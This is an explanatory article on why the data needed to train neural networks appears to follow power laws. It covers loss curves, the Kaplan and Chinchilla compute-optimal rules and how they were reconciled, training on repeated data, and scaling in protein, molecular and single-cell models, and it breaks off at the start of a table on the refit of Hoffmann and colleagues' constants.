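# Why the data needed to train AI models may follow a power law

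## What it means for needed data to follow a power law

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters on examples to improve the network's predictions. More examples usually help, and the error tends to fall as a power law in the amount of data. This means that each further cut in error of, say, a tenth requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. Researchers have found this pattern in translation, speech recognition, image classification and language modeling, and developers plan large training runs around it. Researchers still don't know why it holds.

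### Training, loss and learning curves

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web scrape of about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 different tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average of these losses over a lot of text is the cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%. A loss of zero would mean giving the right token a probability of 100% every time.

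Gradient descent is the standard way to bring the loss down. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Every parameter then takes a small step in the downhill direction:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In practice, the computer estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, because using the whole dataset every time would take too much computation (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*).

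A learning curve plots the loss on new, unseen examples against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many possible training sets of each size, because any single set may give an unusually high or low loss. Many neural-network researchers also use the name for a plot of loss against the number of gradient steps, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, adds a third usage (loss as a joint function of model size, data and compute) and warns that calling a curve exponential or power-law means nothing unless one specifies the horizontal axis. The first two plots are easy to confuse for large language models because these models typically go through their text about once, so steps and data rise together.

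### Power laws, exponentials and logarithms

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^a. When loss falls with data as a power law, the exponent a is negative, and each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the loss fell exponentially, each fixed amount of data added would multiply it by the same factor. If it fell logarithmically, each doubling of the data would subtract a fixed amount from it.

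Suppose the error is 1 after 1,000 examples and 0.5 after 2,000. If the curve is exponential, every further thousand examples halves the error, and by 8,000 it is below 0.01. If it is a power law, the next halving takes 2,000 more examples and the one after that takes 4,000, so the error at 8,000 is 0.125. A logarithmic curve through the same two points reaches zero at 4,000 and then goes negative, so it can describe an error only over a limited range.

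In a very simple world, learning would be exponential. Novikov considers a learner who encounters K equally common situations at random and masters each one the first time. After D encounters, the share of situations not yet mastered is about e^(−D/K). If some situations are much rarer than others, the same learner's curve can become a power law. The sub-problem theories build on this idea.

On a plot with both axes logarithmic, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. An exponential is straight when only the loss axis is logarithmic. Telling the two apart takes careful fitting over a wide range of data sizes. For example, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports fits to small networks that learned to predict random walks on a graph. The best exponential in the amount of data had about 24 times the squared error of the power law.

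Log-log plots also make the result look better than it is. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in Kaplan and colleagues' plot of loss against compute, the line descends steadily from corner to corner, yet cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute.

Real learning curves are power laws only over part of their length. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, describe three regions. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing; their image classifiers stayed in this region until they had roughly 25 images per category. With more data, the error falls as a power law. Finally, the curve should flatten at an error that no amount of data removes, though Hestness and colleagues observed this only on toy problems. Some curves do not fit this pattern, and Viering and Loog collect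 cases in which more data makes the result worse.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that data needs "follow a power law" may mean any of these:

1. On a given task, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data.
2. The amount of data worth using grows as a power of the model's size.
3. Harder tasks need more data, and the amount grows in some regular way with difficulty.

The statement about loss concerns one task and a model large enough not to be the bottleneck. It gives the price of an improvement.

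The statement about model size is a rule for proportioning a training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the two ways to get the proportions wrong: a model too small for its data cannot represent what the data contain, and a model too large for its data has parameters that training never puts to good use. To see where the rule comes from, let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and write the loss as

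L = E + A·N^(−a_N) + B·D^(−a_D)

where A and B are constants and E is a floor. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D. Minimizing L for a fixed amount of compute gives the condition a_N·A·N^(−a_N) = a_D·B·D^(−a_D), and therefore D ∝ N^s with s = a_N/a_D.

Because s is a ratio, two steep exponents and two shallow ones can give the same s, so a sizing rule alone doesn't show how much more data or how many more parameters a given improvement requires. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that data and parameters should grow in about equal proportion, but in their fit the loss fell only slowly as each grew. "Worth using" is also ambiguous. Kaplan and colleagues' rule that a model 8 times larger needs about 5 times the data (s = 0.74) is meant to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorizes the training examples instead of learning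 patterns that apply to new ones. For a fixed compute budget, they recommended a split in which data grew much more slowly than that.

The statement about difficulty compares different tasks, and it has the weakest support. The closest results come from classical learning theory, which Novikov summarizes. One family of bounds uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the richness of the set of rules a learner must choose from. The data needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to this dimension. Another family covers functions of d input variables with smoothness r. The best guaranteed error falls as D^(−2r/(2r+d)), so halving it takes 2^(1+d/2r) times the data. With r = 1, that is 64 times for 10 variables and 2,048 times for 20. Needed data therefore grows roughly linearly with difficulty on one measure and exponentially on the other. These are guarantees for idealized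 learners, and they are often loose. A loss curve measured on a single body of text cannot show which, if either, describes real networks as their tasks get harder.

### How much data a target loss takes

For a sufficiently large model the size term drops out, leaving

L = E + B·D^(−a_D)

The floor E exists because text is partly unpredictable. If a sentence reports the result of a fair coin toss, no model can achieve an average loss below ln 2, about 0.69 nats, on the word that gives the result. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that cross-entropy loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given its context, plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call these two parts the irreducible and the reducible loss.

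Solving for D gives the data needed to reach a target loss L:

D = (B / (L − E))^(1/a_D)

Halving the reducible loss L − E multiplies the data needed by 2^(1/a_D), whatever the value of B. Because the exponent is the reciprocal of a_D, this factor is large when a_D is small.

| Data exponent a_D | Data multiple to cut reducible loss by 10% | to halve it | to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
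| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.28 | 1.5 | 12 | 3,700 |
| 0.095 | 3.0 | 1,500 | 34 billion |

The first two exponents are the standard theoretical values. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the third to language models, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted the fourth.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, E = 1.69 nats and B = 410.7. For Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula attributes about 0.16 nats of a total loss of about 1.94 to the shortage of data. Halving that 0.16 would take nearly 17 trillion tokens and bring the total to about 1.86, an improvement of 4%. The last small reductions in loss may still account for much of what people care about. Henighan and colleagues found that image models given further training for classification kept getting better at it even where their original loss had almost stopped falling.

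People were calculating data needs this way before large language models existed. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) estimates how much data five applications would need to reach accuracy targets set by experts, which were 1.4 to 3.9 times better than the best systems of the day. The estimates ranged from 33 times the existing datasets for speech recognition to 971 times for character-level language modeling.

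The 1,500-fold figure is the increase in data needed to halve the *total* loss, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted L = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D_c is a constant and the floor E is zero. At the full size of their dataset, the formula gives a loss of about 2.1 nats, and half of that is well below the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text and different tokens, but halving the total loss may be impossible with any amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues knew the power law could not continue forever, since language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no departure from it in the range they tested.

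Leaving out the floor also makes the exponent look smaller, an effect that *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) notes in a simple model of image recovery. If the loss has a floor E, the slope of total loss on a log-log plot is a_D multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, (L − E)/L. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for a very large model, that slope would be 0.19 at 22 million tokens and 0.07 at 23 billion, the two ends of the range Kaplan and colleagues covered. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.095 lies between these values. Much of the gap between "12 times" and "1,500 times" may therefore arise because the first figure is for halving the reducible loss and the second is for halving the total loss.

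### The loss surface

Some explanations of the power law depend on how gradient descent searches for parameters that lower the loss. We can picture training as a walk through a landscape in thick fog. Each location is one setting of the parameters, and the height of the ground is the loss. The walker can feel only the slope underfoot, so they step downhill and then feel the slope again.

The walker may get stuck in a local minimum, the bottom of a small hollow where every short step leads up, although a far deeper valley lies over the ridge. Or the walker may come to a plateau, a wide stretch of nearly level ground. A way down exists, but the slope is so faint that it is hard to tell which way is down, and progress is slow because the length of each step is proportional to the slope.

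Plateaus increase the amount of data needed for training. Each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the slope. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so a slope one-tenth as steep takes about a hundred times as many examples to estimate with the same relative precision. When a model sees each example only once, every step across the plateau also uses new data.

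The picture has two horizontal dimensions, but real networks have millions or billions. Lavie and colleagues report a common belief that bad local minima are rare in so many dimensions, because a local minimum has to be a low point in every direction at once. Saddle points, which are low in some directions and high in others, are the more common obstacle, and the noise in the gradient helps the walk escape them.

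### Why a power law, and what sets its exponent?

Classical theory mostly predicts power laws with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which means that halving the error takes 4 or 2 times as much data. In their 2017 experiments, Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. At the low end of that range, halving the error takes about 20,000 times as much data. Better network designs lowered the error curves but did not change their slopes, which suggests that the slope comes from the task or the data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and six years later Lavie and colleagues still describe the origin of the laws as an active area of research.

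An explanation has to account for both the exponent and why the curve is a power law rather than, say, an exponential. The shape is easier to match. Novikov shows that differences among learners, among the frequencies of situations, or among the rates at which parts of an error shrink can produce the same power-law curve, so a good fit cannot by itself identify the cause.

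## Measured growth of data needs in trained models

### Data exponents in several domains

Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data increases in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained a leading network design on subsets of a large dataset, roughly doubling the subset each time over two to three orders of magnitude. At each size they searched for the model that did best on held-out examples, so in most of their curves the model grows along with the data.

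| Task | Data exponent a_D | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling, words | 0.066 | D^0.69 to D^0.78 |
| Language modeling, characters | 0.094 to 0.095 | D^0.78 to D^0.92 |
| Translation | 0.128 | no estimate |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | no estimate |
| Image classification | 0.309 | D^0.57 |

Ten times the data halves the image classifier's error but lowers the word model's loss by only 14%. The exponent also depends on whether the model is allowed to grow with the data. Translation models of fixed size had steeper curves, with an exponent of 0.30 or 0.36 depending on the size, which flattened once the models ran out of capacity. The 0.128 in the table comes from a curve joining the results of the best model at each amount of data.

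In language modeling and image classification, data grew faster than the size of the best model, in proportion to that size raised to a power s between about 1.1 and 1.7.

Kaplan and colleagues covered a far wider range of model sizes but only one domain. They trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They isolated the effect of size by training every model on the full dataset almost until its loss stopped improving, and found a_N = 0.076. They isolated the effect of data by training a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the loss on test text stopped falling, and found a_D = 0.095. According to these fits, ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 16%, and ten times as much data lowers it by 20%.

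Henighan and colleagues then applied a similar method to images, video, text paired with images, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They mostly varied model size and compute, and only occasionally varied the amount of data. Loss followed a power law plus a floor in every domain. The size exponent a_N was 0.24 for images of 8 by 8 pixels and 0.13 for images of 32 by 32, compared with 0.07 for language. Some of the gap between images and language may come from differences in fitting, because the image fits included a floor and the language fit did not.

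### Two data rules from one set of experiments

Kaplan and colleagues also varied model size and data together, and fitted the results with one formula:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(a_N/a_D) + D_c/D]^(a_D)

N_c and D_c are constants. The formula reduces to (N_c/N)^(a_N) when data are unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to (D_c/D)^(a_D) when model size is unlimited.

To see how much data a larger model needs, divide the loss by what the same model would reach with unlimited data:

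L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) = [1 + (D_c/D)·(N/N_c)^(a_N/a_D)]^(a_D)

This ratio measures the penalty for having too little data. It depends on N and D only through N^(a_N/a_D)/D, so it stays constant if D ∝ N^(a_N/a_D). The joint fit gave a_N = 0.076 and a_D = 0.103, so s = 0.74. Varying data alone gave a slightly smaller a_D of 0.095. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that about 5,000·N^0.74 tokens would keep the penalty within the random variation between runs. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of their dataset.

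The formula describes models that could train on their data repeatedly until they stopped improving. When compute is limited, however, a large model stopped early may beat a smaller one trained to the end. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted the loss against model size and the number of training steps, and looked for the best split of each compute budget. They found N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27. Eliminating C gives D ∝ N^(0.27/0.73), or s = 0.37. A model trained this way stops when its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

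The two rules can't both hold indefinitely. If model size grows with compute as C^0.73, data must grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, but the compute-optimal schedule increases data only as C^0.27. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that amount of data. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that at least one of their laws had to fail by then.

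Henighan and colleagues found the same kind of crossing in image models and suggested that the balance between model size and data might eventually change. But within the range they tested, the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 for every type of data, which implies D ∝ N^0.4. They considered this strong evidence that data should grow more slowly than model size, even allowing for significant errors. However, they used similar methods throughout, so the agreement across data types does not rule out an error common to all of them.

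### Equal growth of data and parameters

For language, Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the compute-optimal rule two years later. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths and, at 1,500 levels of compute, picked the run with the lowest loss. Data and parameters both grew as C^0.50.
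- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a valley whose lowest point marks the best size. This gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51.
- They fitted the additive formula, which has separate terms for model size and data, to all the runs and got a_N = 0.34 and a_D = 0.28. This gave N ∝ C^0.46 and D ∝ C^0.54. Other researchers later refitted the formula and got different constants.

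The corresponding values of s are 1.0, 1.04 and 1.17. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan's group partly to how the step size changed during the earlier runs.

| Rule | s | Data for a model 10 times larger | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, best fit to the data (word models) | 1.45 | 28 times | not considered |
| Kaplan and colleagues, avoiding overfitting | 0.74 | 5.5 times | not considered |
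| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal | 0.37 | 2.3 times | 23 times |
| Henighan and colleagues, compute-optimal | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 25 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss at each compute level | 1.0 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 1.17 | 15 times | 150 times |

Small differences in s lead to large differences in estimated data needs over a long extrapolation. For a model with 10 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' first method gives 205 billion tokens and the fitted formula gives 410 billion. For a trillion parameters, the estimates are 21 trillion and 94 trillion.

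They tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times the data. It outperformed Gopher on nearly every task, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. In a smaller trial at 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps of training), a model of the size they recommended also outperformed one sized by Kaplan's rule.

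These trials show that the older allocation wasted compute, but they are weaker evidence that s is exactly 1. Only two of the runs were at Gopher's scale, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw the curve for the best model size bend slightly at high compute, which would mean using even smaller models and more data. The best allocation is also hard to locate because the compute needed changes little near the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

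### Newer measurements on language models

Hoffmann and colleagues' result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one, which is cheaper to run, on far more tokens. Actual training runs can therefore use far more data than the compute-optimal amount.

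Recent measurements still disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) estimates this ratio from the Farseer runs, a large collection of language-model training runs, without assuming a formula for the loss. The ratio fell with compute, roughly as C^(−0.14), which corresponds to s of about 0.75. The additive formula fitted to the same runs predicts a nearly constant ratio. At 2×10^25 FLOPs, ten times the compute the data covers, the additive formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the estimates made without a formula give 20 to 40.

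*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) analyzes the Farseer runs too, but groups them by compute and finds the lowest point of each group's curve. The best model size then grows as C^(1/2), which means s = 1. Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs also give s = 1. The Farseer runs have therefore yielded both 0.75 and 1. Such disagreements are probably more likely because the curves are flat near their lowest points, so a small change in how a curve is drawn can move its lowest point a long way.

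The number 20 also depends on how the text is cut into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varies the average length of a token and finds that data and parameters both grow at close to C^0.5. The number of bytes of text per parameter stays constant across tokenizers. If one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another averages 5, then 20 tokens per parameter with the first corresponds to 16 with the second.

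### Proteins, molecules and cells

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so a model can learn to predict its sequence much as a language model predicts text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters on a collection of 939 million protein sequences. Some models predicted the next amino acid (the causal objective), while others filled in hidden amino acids using the sequence on both sides (the masked objective).

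For the causal objective, N grew as C^0.578 and D as C^0.421, so s is about 0.73. For the masked objective, the exponents were 0.776 and 0.230, so s is about 0.30. A causal model ten times larger should therefore get about 5 times the data, and a masked model only twice the data. Both objectives were tested on the same sequences and over the same range of compute, so the data alone cannot determine s. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may learn more from each example with the masked objective.

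Researchers had often trained earlier protein models on many passes through one smaller dataset. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 13 passes through such a dataset, the causal version gained little from its extra size and the masked version overfitted badly. Adding more varied sequences largely solved both problems. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) also found a plateau in training loss. After a single pass through a reduced dataset, their 35-million-parameter model predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion parameters or more.

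The best number of tokens per parameter also changes with compute in models that read written representations of molecules. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that it fell steadily as compute rose from about 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPs, for every representation tested. Those compute budgets are far smaller than those in the language experiments.

There is less evidence from single cells. In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) hid 15% of the gene-activity readings from each cell and trained models to reconstruct them. With 200,000 cells and 512 genes, the error fell toward a floor as the models grew, with a_N of about 0.27. The largest model, with 100 million parameters, did slightly worse than the one with 19 million.

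Kendiukhov then trained the 19-million-parameter model on between 25,000 and 200,000 cells and found almost no change in error. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the model went through the smallest dataset about 80 times and the largest about 10 times. Because repetition varied together with the amount of data, the result does not establish that the data power law fails, and Kendiukhov treats it as inconclusive. Measuring a_D for such data would require runs long enough to make full use of each dataset.

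### Training on the same data more than once

The compute-optimal rules assume that a model sees each token once. A developer with too little text can go over it several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed the first scaling law for this case. They replaced D in the additive formula with an effective amount of data:

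D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. The first few repeats count almost as much as new text. Later ones add less and less, and D_eff never exceeds U·(1 + R*). The formula therefore predicts that loss levels off when the data is repeated many times.

In practice the loss can rise again. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports such increases both in general training and in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

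L = E + A·N^(−a_N) + B·D^(−a_D) + P·R·N/U

where D now counts repeated tokens and P is a fitted constant. Repetition still reduces the third term, but the penalty grows with every epoch, and it grows faster for large models and small datasets.

Lovelace and colleagues checked the recommendations by training the models. With 500 million unique tokens, they first followed the ordinary additive formula, which treats repeats as new text. Doubling the compute from 10^19 to 2×10^19 FLOPs worsened perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, from 18.95 to 20.44. For the larger budget, their most detailed formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs instead of 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. This lowered perplexity to 17.73, an improvement in loss of about 0.14 nats. They also found that strong weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters toward zero, reduced the overfitting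 penalty by about 70%.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats more directly, by finding how much fresh text would bring the same model to the same loss. In the main experiments, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after roughly 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This is around 5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 at 300.

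Their fit also relates the amount of unique text to the largest model worth training. With 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. With a billion, it came at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond those points, extra compute raised the predicted loss no matter how it was split between parameters and epochs. This suggests that unique data must grow a little faster than model size, even when data can be repeated.

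Lovelace and colleagues succeeded with 2.2 billion parameters on the same number of unique tokens for which Chai and Xiong found a limit of 164 million. These results may not conflict, because Chai and Xiong considered only runs with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and the 2.2-billion-parameter run had about 0.7. The two groups also used different text and training settings. Limited data may therefore support much larger models, as long as they train only briefly.

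The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong found that going over one chunk of the data several times before moving to the next could raise the loss by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, with the same token counts. A formula in only N, D and U cannot capture this effect.

Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds the price of data to the compute-optimal calculation, using a formula that fits vision, scientific and language models. When data are free, the result is the usual compute-optimal one. As data become more expensive, the best plan shifts toward smaller datasets and more epochs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares fine-tuning runs of equal length on long written-out reasoning, and finds that many passes over a small set can beat one pass over a larger set.

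### Prediction without an explanation

When the training method is fixed, loss curves are regular enough to forecast the results of expensive runs. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss by fitting a power law, plus a constant for the loss that remains however much compute is used, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate. This supports extrapolation over about four orders of magnitude of compute for one developer's data and methods, but other developers can't infer from it which exponent to expect.

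Researchers can forecast the loss successfully without knowing why it falls as it does. Hestness and colleagues measured similar slopes for different network designs, which suggests that the slope depends on the task or the data. But with the same image classifiers and the same images, the exponent was 0.309 when only the top guess counted and 0.488 when any of the top five guesses could be correct. Anyone who derives the exponent from the data therefore has to specify which measure of error the derivation applies to.

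## How the fitted curves have been tested and disputed

Researchers can measure a trained model's loss directly, but they have to infer an exponent by fitting a formula to the losses of many models. Some disagreements between published exponents come from the fitting, and others come from flaws in the small training runs used for it.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

To fit a curve, researchers choose which model sizes to train and on how many tokens. They train the models, measure each one's loss on held-out text, and search for the constants that bring a formula's predictions closest to those losses. The additive formula has five constants: E, A, B, a_N and a_D.

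Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the standard search for the best-fitting curve, which follows Hoffmann and colleagues' third method. For each run, a program compares the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured loss, so a 1% miss counts equally at a loss of 4 and at a loss of 2. The penalty, called the Huber loss, grows with the square of the miss up to about 0.1% and in proportion to the miss beyond that, which stops a few odd runs from dominating the fit. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, the program repeats it from a grid of starting guesses (4,500 in Hoffmann and colleagues' version) and keeps the best result.

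Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) avoid the five-constant formula in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They use a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' second method, which finds the best model size for each of several compute budgets. They add random noise to the losses many times to see how far the best size moves. Then they fit a straight line through the best sizes on log-log axes, giving less weight to budgets where the best size moved a lot. Repeating the fit on the noisy versions gives a 95% confidence interval for the slope.

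For the full formula, researchers can get an interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, refit the formula, and do this thousands of times. Either kind of interval covers only random variation. If the formula is wrong, or if all the small models had a poor training setup, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. Many forecasts have no interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods produce only a single best curve.

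### How a wrong floor changes the exponent

Suppose the true loss is 1.8 + 1.6·(D/10^9)^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens. Measurements at 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens then give losses of 3.40, 2.60 and 2.20. To estimate the exponent, we subtract an assumed floor from each loss and draw a straight line on log-log axes through the first and last points.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Data multiple to halve the loss above the floor | Error at the middle point | Predicted loss at 10 trillion tokens |
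|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1,600 | +5.2% | 1.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 25 | +2.0% | 1.76 |
| 1.8 (true) | 0.30 | 10 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 2.0 | 0.42 | 5 | −2.7% | 2.03 |

Assuming too low a floor makes the fitted exponent too small, and assuming too high a floor makes it too large. The only sign of the error in the data is that the curve misses the middle point by a few percent. With an assumed floor of 0 or 1.5, the curve forecasts a loss at 10 trillion tokens that is too low for any model to reach.

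*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines why two groups got different exponents for loss against compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and got 0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which has a floor, implies 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the version of its constants. Pearce and Song used that formula to generate artificial losses at the model sizes Kaplan's group had used, counted compute the same way the group had, and fitted a curve without a floor. They got 0.066 to 0.069, close to the original 0.057. The missing floor explains only part of the gap, because the small models and the way of counting compute also contribute. Pearce and Song also found that a curve without a floor fits well over the range Kaplan's group tested, so the group had little visible reason to add one.

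### Why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups disagreed

The larger dispute was about how fast the best model size grows with compute, C. Kaplan's group estimated that it grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's group estimated C^0.50. Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference to how Kaplan's group counted parameters.

Kaplan's group left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a large model the table is a small share of the parameters, but in a small model it can be most of them. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' model designs, Pearce and Song estimate that

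total parameters ≈ N + 47,500·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embedding. At N = 1 million the embedding adds 4.7 million parameters, and at N = 1 billion it adds only 47 million. A thousandfold increase in N is therefore only about a 180-fold increase in total size. Leaving out the embedding also makes small models look cheaper to train than they are, so small budgets seem to favor even smaller models. Both effects make the best model size appear to grow too fast with compute.

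Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann and colleagues' formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, leaving out embedding parameters as Kaplan had. The best model size for a compute budget C then grew as C^0.74 to C^0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and analyzed the same runs using both parameter counts. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

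Porian and colleagues tested the explanation on larger models, with 5 to 901 million parameters, in over 900 training runs on two web datasets. They began with a close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' setup and corrected one feature at a time. The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to allow for an inefficient batch size.

| Setup after each change | Exponent of C, RefinedWeb | Exponent of C, OpenWebText2 | Implied s, RefinedWeb |
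|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Match the step-size decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Tune the optimizer and drop the decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.01 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

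Warm-up is an opening phase of training in which the step size rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's group used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For a small model on a small budget, this could be longer than the best length for the whole run. The extra tokens needed to finish the warm-up made the best amount of data look too large at small budgets, so it appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

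The last correction concerns the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Kaplan's group used batches of about 520,000 tokens, so the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the step size and an averaging setting separately for each model size.

Hoffmann's group had partly blamed the earlier runs' schedules for shrinking the step size, which did not match the length of the runs. Matching them changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant step size. Pearce and Song also found little effect in their tiny models. Shrinking the step size has little effect on the best split between parameters and data, though it does lower the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that this benefit grows with compute.

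In partial defense of the Kaplan result, all of these problems fade as models grow, so the method would probably have given better answers at larger scale. Porian and colleagues tuned their optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias their correction toward the ratio that Hoffmann's group recommended, but they checked their tuning results and judged the effect small.

The correction also casts doubt on the exponent of roughly 0.7 that Henighan and colleagues found for every type of data. According to Porian and colleagues, that study used the same compute count and long warm-up, though it tuned its smaller models. In their own test, which had both problems but a tuned optimizer, the exponent on text was 0.72. The agreement across types of data may therefore reflect a shared error.

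### The refit of Hoffmann's third method

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants contained a mistake. Their third method, the five-constant formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while their other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the conflict without access to the original data. They recovered 245 runs from a published figure by reading each point's position and converting its color to a loss accurate to about 0.01. Five runs with very little data for their model size had unusually high losses, so the main fit excludes them.

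| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit, 240 runs (standard error) | Refit, all 245 runs (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
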